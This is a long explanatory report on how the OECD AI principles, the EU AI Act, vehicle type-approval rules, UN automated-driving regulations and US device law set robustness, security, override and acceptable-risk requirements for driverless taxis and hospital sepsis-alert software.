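# Robustness, security and fail-safe requirements for high-risk AI in vehicles and healthcare

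## What the OECD principle asks for

Self-driving cars and hospital software that predicts illness rely on artificial intelligence, and both can hurt people when they go wrong. Regulators and engineers need to decide what these systems must withstand, how to protect them from attack, and what should happen when they fail. A common starting point is a short set of principles from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of 38 mostly wealthy countries that agrees on policy standards.

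The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) was the first intergovernmental standard on AI. It contains five principles for everyone involved with AI and five recommendations to governments. The G20 (2019) adopted its safety principle word for word a few weeks later. By May 2024 the Recommendation had 47 adherents, including the European Union, according to *Evolving with innovation*, an OECD article on that year's revision.

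The Recommendation does not legally bind its adherents. It is a political commitment, and the other members expect each adherent to do its best to follow it. The OECD revised it in November 2023 to update the definition of an AI system, and again in May 2024, when it rewrote much of Principle 1.4, "Robustness, security and safety".

### A taxi and a hospital alert

Two systems help to test what the principle means. One is a driverless taxi, a car with an automated driving system (ADS). An ADS is hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task within stated conditions. The software uses data from cameras and other sensors to steer, brake and accelerate with nobody at the wheel. The other system is a hospital's sepsis alert. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment matters. The alert program calculates a risk score from the pulse, temperature,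 laboratory results and similar data in a patient's electronic record, and notifies a nurse or doctor when the score passes a threshold.

An error in the taxi's software changes how the taxi moves within a fraction of a second. An error in the sepsis alert reaches the patient only through a clinician, who may catch it but may also have stopped paying attention after repeated false alarms. Switching off the taxi creates a new danger if it stops in a tunnel. If the alert is switched off, the ward can go back to finding sepsis without it, provided the nurses have stayed in practice.

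High-risk AI systems in both vehicles and healthcare usually contain models learned from data. In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rules, such as "raise an alert if the temperature is above 38 °C and the pulse is above 90". A colleague can read that rule, dispute it and change it. For a learned model, engineers collect many past cases labelled with the right answer, such as whether each patient developed sepsis, and a training procedure adjusts a large set of numbers until the model's outputs match the answers. Usually none of those numbers on its own corresponds to "pulse above 90".

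Engineers often use machine learning because they cannot write the rule themselves. Nobody can fully define what a pedestrian looks like to a camera at dusk, half hidden behind a van and pushing a bicycle. Training examples take the place of the missing definition, which makes the system hard to specify. The examples never cover every case, so engineers have to test how the model behaves outside them. The model also learns whatever answers the data contain, so if a hospital's records label only billed cases as sepsis, a model trained on them will predict billing.

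### The text, clause by clause

Clause (a) of Principle 1.4 covers a system's entire lifecycle. The OECD divides this into seven phases: planning and design, data collection and processing, model building, testing, deployment, operation and monitoring, and retirement. The phases need not happen in order. For example, a taxi company that finds its cars braking for steam from manholes goes back to collecting data and testing while the fleet is still on the road, and it may retire the system at any point during operation.

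Throughout their lifecycle, systems should "function appropriately" in three kinds of conditions. Normal use means, for example, the taxi driving on the streets and in the weather its makers planned for. Foreseeable use or misuse covers what the makers did not intend but could have expected, such as passengers opening the door in traffic or teenagers stepping in front of the car to make it stop. It also covers a tired doctor reading the absence of an alert as proof that a patient has no sepsis, which the vendor never promised. What counts as foreseeable changes with experience, since once one hospital has reported a misuse, the next vendor can hardly call it unforeseeable. "Other adverse conditions" is open-ended and can include heavy rain, a dead camera, a network fault that delays laboratory results by six hours, or an attack.

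In all these conditions the system should not pose "unreasonable" safety or security risks. A hazard is a possible source of harm, such as a two-tonne car moving among pedestrians. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. The hazard remains while the taxi is driving, but driving more slowly or detecting people sooner lowers the risk. Risk is unreasonable when it exceeds the level that a law, a standard or society accepts for the use in question. The OECD sets no figure for that level. Its commentary, *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)*, points to existing law, such as consumer protection, and leaves governments to determine how far that law applies to AI.

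Clause (b) says there should be mechanisms to override, repair or decommission a system safely if it risks causing "undue harm" or exhibits "undesired behaviour". A person overrides a system by stopping it or replacing its decision, as when a remote operator orders the taxi to pull over or a doctor starts antibiotics although the score is low. Repair changes the system itself. Repairing a learned model is less simple than correcting a line of code, because retraining that fixes one error can change the outputs for other inputs. Decommissioning ends the system's use. This should also be done safely, because a hospital may harm patients if it removes the alert overnight without telling staff who have come to rely on it.

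Undesired behaviour is enough to trigger clause (b), even if nobody is in danger. The duty is loose, because mechanisms should exist only "as appropriate" and the OECD does not specify who may use them, how fast an override must work or what takes over afterwards. Clause (c) concerns the integrity of information, chiefly AI-generated misinformation, and is of little relevance to cars or hospital wards.

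### Robust, secure, safe

The principle's title names three separate properties, and the taxi can have any one of them without the other two. Robustness is the ability to keep performing acceptably when inputs, surroundings or components are not as expected. Security is protection against people who deliberately try to change, disable or steal from a system. Safety, in the sense of clause (a), is the absence of unreasonable risk of harm.

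A self-driving car is robust if it drives as well in sleet with a broken camera as it does on a dry afternoon. But if its designers have set it to pass cyclists with thirty centimetres to spare, it will do so reliably in all weather and still be unsafe. It is also insecure if it carries out any radio command without checking the sender.

The taxi could also be secure without being robust or safe. Suppose its makers have locked down every connection, so that no outsider can alter the software or send the car orders, but it carries on at full speed when low sun blinds its cameras.

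A self-driving taxi can be safe without being robust or secure. Suppose its poor software makes it stall at puddles, and it is easy to hijack because it has no passwords. It would still be safe in a fenced, empty yard, with nobody aboard and a mechanical limiter holding it to walking pace, because there would be nobody for it to hurt.

Safety is therefore a property of a system in a particular use, not of the software alone. A taxi that is safe in a closed yard will not stay safe for long outside it unless it is also robust and secure. In its *Report on the Implementation of the OECD Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence*, the OECD (2024) analyses the three together because poor digital security can make a connected car or a household appliance dangerous. In *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)*, it goes further and counts resistance to digital security risks as part of robustness.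 There is a practical case for keeping robustness and security apart, though, because attackers, unlike rain, adapt when engineers improve the cameras.

### What changed in 2024

The revision left only clause (a) of the 2019 principle in place and extended it to cover security risks as well as safety risks.

| Provision | 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4(a) | Appropriate functioning, no unreasonable safety risk | The same, with security risks added |
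| 1.4(b) | Traceability of data, processes and decisions | Override, repair and safe decommissioning |
| 1.4(c) | Risk management in each lifecycle phase | Information integrity |
| 1.5 | Accountability for proper functioning | The same, with traceability and a longer text on risk management |

The OECD linked the override clause to the fear that humans might lose control of AI, a leading topic at the AI Safety Summit that the United Kingdom convened in November 2023. That debate concerned much more powerful systems than a sepsis alert, but the clause is not limited to them and also applies to a hospital program with a faulty data feed. Human control was not entirely new to the Recommendation. In 2019, Principle 1.2, on human values, already called for safeguards such as a "capacity for human determination", a phrase that the OECD replaced in 2024 with human agency and oversight.

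Traceability means keeping records that let someone later work out how a system produced a given output. The OECD moved traceability and risk management to the accountability principle because they apply to all the principles, not only to safety. A taxi company keeps all its duties, but it now has to read both principle 1.4, for the result it should achieve, and principle 1.5, for the records and risk management needed to achieve it.

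The move also affects counts of laws by principle. In *The 2024 update to the OECD AI Principles*, Giardini and Fritz (2024) re-sorted the 74 types of regulatory requirement they use to compare national AI rules. The share under accountability rose to 32 percent and the share under Principle 1.4 shrank, although no country had changed its rules.

### Where the "fallback plan" comes from

The OECD's text does not use the word "fallback", a long-standing engineering term that entered European AI policy through the High-Level Expert Group on AI (AI HLEG), which advised the European Commission. The group's draft guidelines of December 2018 listed ten requirements for trustworthy AI, with safety and robustness as separate items, and placed a "fall back plan" under robustness. After more than 500 comments, the final version, the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019),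 appeared on 8 April, six weeks before the OECD adopted its own principles. One of its seven requirements is "technical robustness and safety", which treats the fallback plan as a safety measure, required "in case something goes wrong".

The draft gave two examples of what a system might do, which were to switch from a statistical procedure to a rule-based one or to ask for a human operator before continuing. If laboratory results stop arriving, the sepsis alert could switch from its learned score to a fixed checklist of pulse and temperature, which is cruder but which a nurse can verify. Asking a human also suits the alert, but it suits a taxi only when there is time to wait for the answer.

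The European phrase and the OECD's wording cover different parts of the problem. A fallback plan specifies in advance what takes over the task, and the system itself may trigger it. Under the OECD's clause (b), people act on the system and can also repair it or withdraw it permanently, which a fallback plan does not include. Neither is enough by itself for a vehicle. If a remote operator overrides the driving software by disengaging it at 60 kilometres an hour, the passengers are worse off unless something else then steers and brakes.

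### From principle to evidence

Nobody can test a car against the words "function appropriately". Between the principle and the test stand law and technical standards.

A law sets out who must do what, and with what consequences. The EU's AI Act does this for the uses it classes as high-risk, and its preamble refers to the expert group's guidelines. The OECD also counts the self-driving laws of Austria, Germany, Denmark, Japan, Lithuania and the United Kingdom as ways of putting Principle 1.4 into practice. A technical standard supplies methods and measurable criteria. In the EU, companies that follow a harmonised standard, meaning a European standard that the EU has cited in its Official Journal, are presumed to comply with the law. The company then provides evidence for its own product, which consists of test reports, operating logs and an argument that ties them together.

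If the adverse condition is a blocked camera, a law might oblige the taxi's maker to ensure that no single sensor failure leads to a crash. A standard might turn this duty into a procedure in which testers cover the front camera at a set speed and in set light, repeat the run a set number of times, and measure where the car stops. The evidence would be the logs of those runs, with reasons to think that the runs represent real streets. Any of these steps can miss something. For example, a car may pass each test and still behave badly on a kind of road that the standard's drafters did not consider.

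In February 2026 the OECD added a tool for companies, the *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*. Due diligence here means looking for and dealing with harm that a company might cause, contribute to or be linked to through its business partners. The OECD (2026) sets out six steps: build responsible conduct into company policy, identify harmful impacts, stop or reduce them, track the results, communicate them, and help put right the harm done. The steps are voluntary and apply along the whole supply chain. For the sepsis alert, they apply to the firm that labels the training data, the vendor that builds the model and the hospital that uses it.

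The detail on clause (b) is the most useful part of the Guidance for Principle 1.4. The OECD advises companies to have quick means to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system whose performance does not match its intended use. It also describes a response plan for companies to draw up before deployment, which lists the events that trigger a correction, the people on the response team, and which decisions are automatic and which an operator makes. Tables match each of the six steps to provisions in the EU AI Act, international standards and other frameworks, though the OECD warns that matching provisions are not equivalent. The Guidance does not set a new threshold for an acceptable system.

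It also leaves each company to decide which risks to put first. All companies are to use the same criteria, likelihood and severity, and severity depends on how grave the harm is, how many people it affects and how far it can be undone. In a hospital, a missed case of sepsis is grave and may be irreversible. A needless alert is minor, but it happens often and wears down the attention that the whole arrangement depends on. The OECD expects a company in this position to monitor both risks and respond to the one that it "considers most significant at that time".

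Two groups that had commented on drafts of the Guidance criticised the final text. TUAC, the committee that represents trade unions at the OECD, objected in *‘Risk-agnostic’ approach of new OECD AI guidance a missed opportunity for workers* that the text contains no concrete actions on specific risks, against which unions could have checked what companies do. It called the Guidance "little more than a collection of broadly available information". OECD Watch, a civil society network, was also disappointed that the Guidance does not list AI's harms, but it valued the six steps and the inclusion of suppliers and users.

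According to *The OECD's new responsible AI guidance*, the OECD's reasons are that risks keep evolving and that jurisdictions define risk management differently. An online tool with use cases was to follow later in 2026. These are fair reasons not to publish a single ranking for both chatbots and cars, but weaker reasons to leave out worked examples for each sector. Makers of cars and medical devices lose little from the omission, because older engineering standards already cover how to assess hazards. A hospital that only buys a sepsis alert probably has less guidance to use.

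## Which systems count as high-risk, and which rules bind them

The OECD's principle applies to all AI systems and does not sort them by risk. "High-risk" is a legal category, which the EU's AI Act of 2024 applies to any system that meets the conditions in Article 6, even if the system has never harmed anyone. The Act sets requirements for high-risk systems on risk management, data quality, documentation, logging, instructions for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. US federal law has no general category of high-risk AI, although it has classified medical devices by risk for decades.

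### Two routes into the category

A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes hiring, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The same text-ranking program can be high-risk when an employer uses it to sort job applicants but not when a library uses it to sort books. A provider (the company that puts a system on the market) can avoid the high-risk label if its system poses no significant risk of harm, but it must document that assessment and register the system in an EU database. Most hospital software is not on the list, but software that ranks emergency patients by urgency is.

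The other route to high-risk status is through the EU product laws listed in Annex I. The AI system must be a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of such a product, and that law must require an outside body to assess the product before sale. For medical devices, this is a notified body, usually a private company that a government has authorised to do the assessments.

Most medical devices with AI need assessment by a notified body and are therefore automatically high-risk, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. Some devices in Class I, the lowest class, may not be high-risk because their makers certify them without a notified body. A sepsis alert will rarely qualify for that exception because EU device law generally puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in Class IIa or higher.

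The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), the first substantial amendment to the Act, narrowed the term "safety component" in July 2026. A component now counts if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. Software used only for convenience, efficiency or other purposes unrelated to safety does not count. The definition therefore excludes a program that picks the cheapest hour to charge the taxi but includes one that recognises pedestrians, even if the manufacturer markets it as a comfort feature.

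### Sections A and B of Annex I

Annex I of the AI Act has two sections, and which one covers a product matters more to its manufacturer than the high-risk label does. Section A includes medical devices, toys and lifts. The Act applies to these products in full, in addition to their own product law, so the vendor of a sepsis alert has to comply with both the Act and the EU's Medical Devices Regulation.

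Cars, aircraft, trains and ships are in Section B, so only a few articles of the Act apply to them. One is the classification rule, and another lets member states permit tests in real-world conditions. Most of the rest amend vehicle, aviation and similar laws so that the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws. The taxi's driving software is therefore high-risk, but the Act places none of the high-risk duties directly on its maker. The European Parliament and Council expect the sectoral laws to incorporate corresponding requirements "in due course", with no date for cars.

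An authority must still approve a driverless car before anyone can sell it in the EU. By contrast, among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, currently involve an outside assessor under the Act. A high-risk hiring program can go on the market based on its maker's own assessment.

### New dates

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for listed uses and a year later for products. The standards, national authorities and assessment bodies that the Act relies on were behind schedule, so the EU postponed both dates through the Digital Omnibus. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline.

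| Route | Example | Main rules | High-risk duties start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex III | Hiring software | AI Act | 2 December 2027 |
| Annex I, Section A | Sepsis alert | AI Act and device law | 2 August 2028 |
| Annex I, Section B | Driverless taxi | Vehicle law | No date under the AI Act |
| Annex I, Section B (moved in 2026) | Factory robot | Machinery law | 2 August 2028, through machinery law |

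Machinery moved from Section A to Section B, but on stricter terms than cars. The Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect those in the Act, and they must apply by 2 August 2028.

Systems already on the market before the deadline are also exempt from the new duties until their design changes significantly. For example, a vendor that has lawfully sold even one copy of its sepsis alert before the deadline can keep selling that model to other hospitals under the exemption. For systems meant for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

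The concession makes sense for a machine whose design stays fixed for a decade, but less so for a learned model, which may need retraining to stay accurate as patients and laboratory methods change. Whether retraining counts as a significant change will probably depend on the case, so a vendor worried that it will count has a reason not to retrain an ageing model.

### The dispute over double rules

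The medical technology industry wanted its products moved to Section B, as machinery was. In *AI Act deal lands* (2026), the trade association MedTech Europe argues that device law already sets rigorous requirements for safety and performance. It says a second layer of rules adds complexity and paperwork without raising standards, and may delay patients' access to new technology. It asked for a single route to market, with any AI requirements written into device law.

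The European Parliament supported that position, but the Council, which represents the member states' governments, opposed it and prevailed. The two institutions explain the outcome in the preamble to the Omnibus, where they argue that the Act complements product law without duplicating it, because it deals with risks specific to AI, including bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness and a lack of transparency. Manufacturers can also assess these risks within their existing risk and quality management systems.

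Some of the Act's duties overlap with device law and other Section A laws. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where those laws already protect people at least as well as the Act does, and which of the Act's duties it will limit as a result. Both sets of rules are due to apply in full from August 2028 unless the Commission limits those duties.

Notified bodies would carry out the assessments under either arrangement. Their association, Team-NB, says that developers would have faced the same requirements under Section B, only written into device law. It adds that the assessment remains a single integrated procedure. If that is right, the industry's complaint about two parallel assessments is weaker. Its complaint about complexity stands, since a manufacturer must still read two laws and work out where they overlap.

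Team-NB is more worried about timing. Notified bodies for medical devices may need a new designation before they can assess AI under the Act, and Team-NB expected that process to begin only in early 2027. The Omnibus lets existing bodies assess high-risk AI under certain conditions for 18 months, but that period ends in January 2028, half a year before the duties start. Team-NB's members would benefit from an easier designation process, but the dates alone suggest a bottleneck.

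The question is also still open politically. According to Taylor Wessing, the Commission proposed in December 2025 to revise device law so that it would be the main framework for devices, with the AI Act applying to them only to a limited extent. This revision may still give the industry what it failed to get in the Omnibus.

### How a driverless car gets approved

In Europe, a car maker needs permission, called type approval, before it sells a new model. The maker submits a vehicle type to a national authority, which examines the documents and arranges tests. Once the authority approves the type, the maker can sell cars that match it without submitting each one.

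The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) extended EU type approval to cars without drivers. It covers vehicles that carry people or goods within a predefined area (such as driverless taxis), vehicles that travel between fixed hubs, and cars that park themselves (automated valet parking). A small-series scheme exempts such vehicles from certain rules written for ordinary cars but caps each type at 1,500 registrations a year across the EU, which is enough for a pilot in a few cities but far too few for a mass-market service.

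*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), in force since 24 March, is a step towards lifting the cap, starting with valet parking. It limits self-parking cars to 30 kilometres an hour and requires them to avoid every collision with people or objects in their path. The manufacturer declares the smallest road user the car can detect. Testers then put an object of that size behind a curve, in a parking space, and at the top and bottom of a ramp. They also check that a person can override the system from inside or outside the car. The approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria. The regulation does not lift the cap for taxis, which must operate at much higher speeds and in less orderly surroundings than a car park.

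Rules for the wider market are coming from the United Nations, which administers two vehicle agreements because countries disagree about who should check cars. Parties to the 1958 Agreement, such as the EU's member states, Japan and the United Kingdom, recognise each other's type approvals. The 1998 Agreement also includes countries outside that system, such as the United States and China. It produces global technical regulations (GTRs), which each country must put into its own law.

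On 24 June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, hosted by the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), voted for one text under each agreement. UN Regulation 185, the subject of UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), covers cars, buses, lorries and light four-wheeled vehicles. The other text is GTR 26. As UNECE's *ADS* (2026) summarises it, manufacturers must have a safety management system and validate the vehicle in simulation, on tracks and on real roads. They must also write a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe) and monitor vehicles after release.

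According to UNECE, Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum that both texts rely more on these elements than on strict pass-or-fail tests. This makes the rules easier to apply to a taxi that will encounter situations no test track can reproduce, but it also leaves more to the judgement of whoever reviews the manufacturer's argument.

As of early December 2026, UN Regulation 185 is not yet law. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, UN News expected the rules to enter into force in about a month, but the treaty procedure is slower. On 30 July 2026 the United Nations (2026) notified the parties to the 1958 Agreement of the draft. The UN will consider the Regulation adopted unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months, by 30 January 2027. It would enter into force on the day of its adoption. The parties look unlikely to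 block it, since the EU, Japan and the United Kingdom all supported the rules in June. Even after adoption, a country that has objected or opted out in time does not have to apply the Regulation.

The forum's committee established GTR 26 in June, and it does not have to wait for an objection period, according to UNECE's *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). But it binds manufacturers only through each country's own rulemaking, as the law firm Sidley explains in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). A country that voted for it must start that process but may decide at the end not to adopt it. China is already writing more detailed mandatory standards based on the GTR, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). These will cover Level 3 systems, which can prompt a driver to take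 over, and Level 4 systems, which need no human driver within their stated conditions.

### Self-certification and device classes in the United States

The United States has no type approval for cars, meaning that no federal regulator approves a model before sale. Under a 1966 law, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets federal safety standards, and each manufacturer certifies that its own vehicles meet them. NHTSA tests some vehicles already on the market, investigates defects and can order a recall. The states decide whether driverless taxis may carry passengers on their roads, and some require a permit.

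Under type approval, a European authority can refuse to approve a taxi that has never injured anyone. NHTSA usually needs evidence of a breach or defect before it can act. Self-certification also works best where a standard is precise. A manufacturer can measure a braking distance and certify the result, but it is harder to certify that a safety case is convincing. How GTR 26 would fit into this system is therefore an important question for US rulemaking. The US Department of Transportation sought views on the draft text in its *Notice and Request for Comment*.

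Medical devices are different, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many of them before sale. It sorts devices into three classes according to the control needed to make them reasonably safe and effective:

- Class I devices, such as bandages, must meet general requirements on matters like registration and labelling. Most reach the market without an FDA review.
- Class II devices, such as infusion pumps, also face special controls, which are requirements for that type of device. The maker usually has to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale.
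- Class III devices, such as implanted defibrillators, need premarket approval, for which the maker normally submits clinical evidence.

A device with no equivalent on the market starts in Class III by default. Its maker can ask the FDA to place it in a lower class through the De Novo procedure. The company Prenosis used it for Sepsis ImmunoScore, an AI program that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, and the FDA authorised the program as a Class II device in April 2024.

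The FDA sorts devices into graded classes, whereas the EU AI Act's high-risk label either applies or doesn't. Under the Act, providers have the same list of duties whether their AI software controls an implanted defibrillator or flags possible sepsis for a nurse. But European device law still puts the two products in different classes, and the Act expects providers to match their measures to the risk, so the FDA and EU approaches differ less in practice than their labels suggest.

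### The state of the European standards

The AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of robustness but leaves how to measure it to harmonised standards. The European Commission explains that systems that meet these standards are presumed to comply, which shifts the burden of proof to the authorities. The Commission has asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards in ten areas, including risk management, logging, human oversight, robustness and cybersecurity.

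Only EN 18286 had been published when CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* presented it as the first standard supporting the Act. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft.

| Standard | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Published in 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Draft, in formal consultation since 28 May 2026 |
| Rest of the prEN 18229 series | Other aspects of trustworthiness, including accuracy and robustness | Draft |
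| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Draft |

EN 18286 covers how a provider should organise its work, such as controlling documents and managing a system over its lifecycle. It does not specify how a sepsis alert should perform when laboratory results arrive late. Following the standard gives a presumption of compliance only after the Commission has reviewed it and cited it in the Official Journal. CEN-CENELEC's announcement of its publication did not mention a citation.

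The draft logging rules in CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* give an idea of how detailed the standards will be. A provider has to ask whether any harm its system could cause would be irreversible. If so, it must keep the logs until somebody could identify the harm and trace its cause. CEN lists 30 May 2027 as the publication date, which is six months before the duties start for listed uses and fourteen months before they start for medical devices. The Commission also has to complete its review in that time. The duties apply even if the standard is late. A vendor would then have to justify its own methods, and its notified body would have to assess them without a standard to check them against.

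### Two borderline cases

Some cars on sale today steer, brake and change lanes while the driver watches the road, ready to take over at any moment. Such a system counts as driver assistance rather than automated driving, because the driver still performs part of the driving task by supervising it. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), on driver control assistance systems, therefore applies to it instead of Regulation 2022/1426 and UN Regulation 185.

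An assistance system that uses AI is very likely still high-risk under the AI Act. Its maker might describe it as a convenience, but it is a safety component because its failure at motorway speed would endanger people. The high-risk label changes little in practice, since cars are in Section B. The distinction that matters to the manufacturer is in vehicle law and depends on who is responsible for watching the road. Two cars with the same cameras and much the same software can fall under different regulations because one maker promises that the car will drive itself and the other tells the driver to stay alert. Drivers who trust the second car too much face some of the same hazards as passengers in the first, but without the protection of rules written for cars in which nobody is watching the road.

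The other case is a doctor who asks a general chatbot whether a feverish patient might have sepsis. Under EU device law, whether a product is a medical device depends on the purpose its manufacturer gives it. A chatbot offered as an all-purpose assistant, with no medical claims, is not a medical device. Answering a doctor's questions is also not a use listed in Annex III, so such a chatbot is not high-risk, even if the doctor relies on it more than on the hospital's approved sepsis alert.

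If a software firm connects the chatbot to patient records and sells it under its own name as a tool for detecting sepsis, this medical purpose makes the firm the provider of a high-risk system. Under the amended Act, the chatbot's original developer must then help by handing over documentation, describing known limitations and giving access for testing. The developer has no such duty if it has clearly specified that customers may not turn its product into a high-risk system, which it can do with one sentence in its terms of use. A firm that ignores this restriction must prove, without any right to the developer's help, that a model it did not build is safe.

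US law also starts from intended use. Since 2016, its definition of a medical device has excluded some software that advises health professionals. Among other conditions, the professional must be able to independently review the basis for each recommendation. A chatbot that cites a published guideline might meet this condition, but one that offers only a fluent explanation probably should not, because the explanation may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

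Companies can apply the intended-purpose test before launch, and makers of general tools do not have to test every conceivable use. The test's weakness is that the risk to patients depends on how doctors actually use a tool, which may differ from what its maker intended. The OECD's principle covers foreseeable use and misuse, so it clearly covers the doctor's chatbot, but it is not binding.

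## Unreasonable risk: how safe is safe enough

The OECD's principle and the laws on vehicles and medical devices allow some risk. A taxi is guaranteed never to hit anyone only if it stays off the road, and a sepsis alert is guaranteed to catch every case only if it goes off for every patient. Makers therefore have to avoid only unreasonable risk, which regulators have defined in several ways that differ mainly in what they compare the system with.

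### Ordinary drivers, careful drivers and medical benefit

The European Commission's 2022 rules for driverless cars define risk as unreasonable if the overall risk to occupants and other road users is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. A driverless taxi, for example, would be compared with human-driven taxis on similar streets. The benchmark is actual human driving, since the definition does not exclude drivers who are tired, drunk or looking at their phones.

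The UN's 2026 texts require a driving system to be free from unreasonable risk and also to drive at least as well as a "competent and careful" human, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 similarly requires ministers to write safety principles that aim for at least the safety of careful and competent drivers, and for safer roads overall. British criminal law already used this standard, since driving that falls below it is the offence of careless driving. Courts apply it to a single piece of driving, whereas the EU's definition concerns the level of risk across all journeys.

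Medical device manufacturers follow ISO 14971, the international standard for managing device risks. The standard does not use human performance as a benchmark or set an acceptable level of risk, so each manufacturer sets its own criteria. The manufacturer estimates how likely and how severe each harm is, then reduces the risks. If a remaining risk, called a residual risk, does not meet the criteria and the manufacturer cannot practicably reduce it further, the manufacturer may still accept it when the medical benefit is greater. For example, an implanted defibrillator sometimes shocks a patient who does not need it, but doctors still implant it because it also restarts hearts. Finally, the manufacturer weighs all the residual risks together against the benefits of the intended use.

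These definitions can lead to different verdicts on the same taxi. Suppose human taxi drivers in a city have four injury crashes per million miles and the driverless taxi has three. Nearly all of its crashes happen because it drives at the speed limit beside rows of parked cars, where a careful driver would slow down in case a child ran out.

- Under the EU definition, the risk is not unreasonable, because three is less than four.
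- Measured against a competent and careful driver, the taxi fails, because such a driver would have slowed down.
- If ISO 14971 applied to taxis, the maker would have to make the car slow down before weighing anything, since that costs passengers only a minute or so. If no remedy existed, the verdict would depend on the benefit. A service that takes dialysis patients to hospital might pass where one that duplicates a bus route would not.

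In practice, an EU authority would consider the Regulation's tests for particular situations as well as the definition. For example, when a pedestrian steps out from behind an obstacle, the car must cut its speed by at least 20 kilometres an hour before any impact. The EU is likely to build UN Regulation 185 into its own type approval soon after adoption, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Unless the Commission then aligns the two definitions, a manufacturer may have to satisfy both.

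### Measuring a careful driver

Crash statistics don't separate careful drivers from ordinary ones. In its comments to the US regulator, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents most car makers selling in the United States, objected that the UN standard defines no baseline and no way to show that a system matches it. This objection is especially important in the United States because the law there requires vehicle safety standards to be objective. The Alliance still supported the global regulation, but asked for measurable criteria based on traffic scenarios.

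It also opposed a clause in the draft under which the system's driving "shall not cause collisions". It argued that stopping distances and blocked sensors make some collisions unavoidable, so the test should be unreasonable risk. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) similarly warns about laws that treat safety as the absence of all risk. Developers have to balance safety against mobility, and such laws leave them unsure of their legal position or keep the technology off the road.

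A proposed amendment to the UN's guidance, recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, treats the careful driver as a general concept and leaves each manufacturer to explain how it applies that concept, allowing for national differences. The guidance presumes no method to be better than another. One method is to have expert assessors ride with human drivers and rate their driving. Measurements from those trips then show the range of behaviour the experts accept as competent, for example in the gap to the car ahead. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) points out that covering Europe's countries and driving cultures would take far more of these studies.

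The EU has set numerical limits for some manoeuvres. If another car cuts in while the taxi is closing on it at 60 kilometres an hour (16.7 metres per second), the taxi must avoid a collision whenever at least 1.64 seconds remain before impact. This limit assumes braking of 6 metres per second squared, a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and 0.3 seconds for the brakes to reach full force: 16.7/(2 × 6) + 0.1 + 0.3/2 = 1.64. Elsewhere in the same annex, the Commission allows approaching drivers 1.5 seconds to react, so the taxi has to do better in this manoeuvre than any careful human could.

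Manufacturers also have to choose an overall target. ISO 21448, the standard for road-vehicle hazards that arise without a fault (such as a camera mistaking a shadow for a wall), lists several grounds for accepting a risk. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes sources for the numbers behind each. A maker can use accident statistics for the market, the criteria already accepted for a comparable system, or an analysis showing that the new system lowers risk overall. It can also show that further reduction is not feasible. These approaches can produce different figures for the same car, so the result depends partly on which one the maker chooses. Test engineers at several companies described this difficulty in *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), and none reported a generally effective way to decide when a system is safe enough.

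### One death in ten million hours

The EU has published one overall figure for acceptable risk, in a footnote to the 2022 Regulation. Using accident data on buses, coaches, lorries and cars, the European Commission suggests that 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation "could be considered" for bringing driverless vehicles to market. The figure is indicative, and a manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that the risk is not unreasonable. The Commission did not change the footnote when it amended the Regulation in March 2026.

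A rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour is one death in ten million hours, or about 1,140 years of continuous driving. A fleet of 3,000 taxis, each driving ten hours a day, would cover that time in eleven months. At an average of 30 kilometres an hour, this rate equals about 0.54 deaths per 100 million miles. The US rate for human drivers has stayed between about 1.1 and 1.4 since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), though that rate includes driving on motorways and country roads. Counting by the hour favours slow vehicles. A taxi averaging 60 kilometres an hour would have to be twice as safe per mile to meet the same hourly rate.

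If deaths occur independently at a constant rate λ, the probability of no deaths in t hours is e^(−λt). This probability falls to 5 percent when λt = ln(20), or about 3.0. At the limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, that takes ln(20)/10⁻⁷ hours, or about 30 million. A company would therefore need about 30 million hours of driving without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its rate is below the limit. At 30 kilometres an hour, that is about 900 million kilometres (560 million miles).

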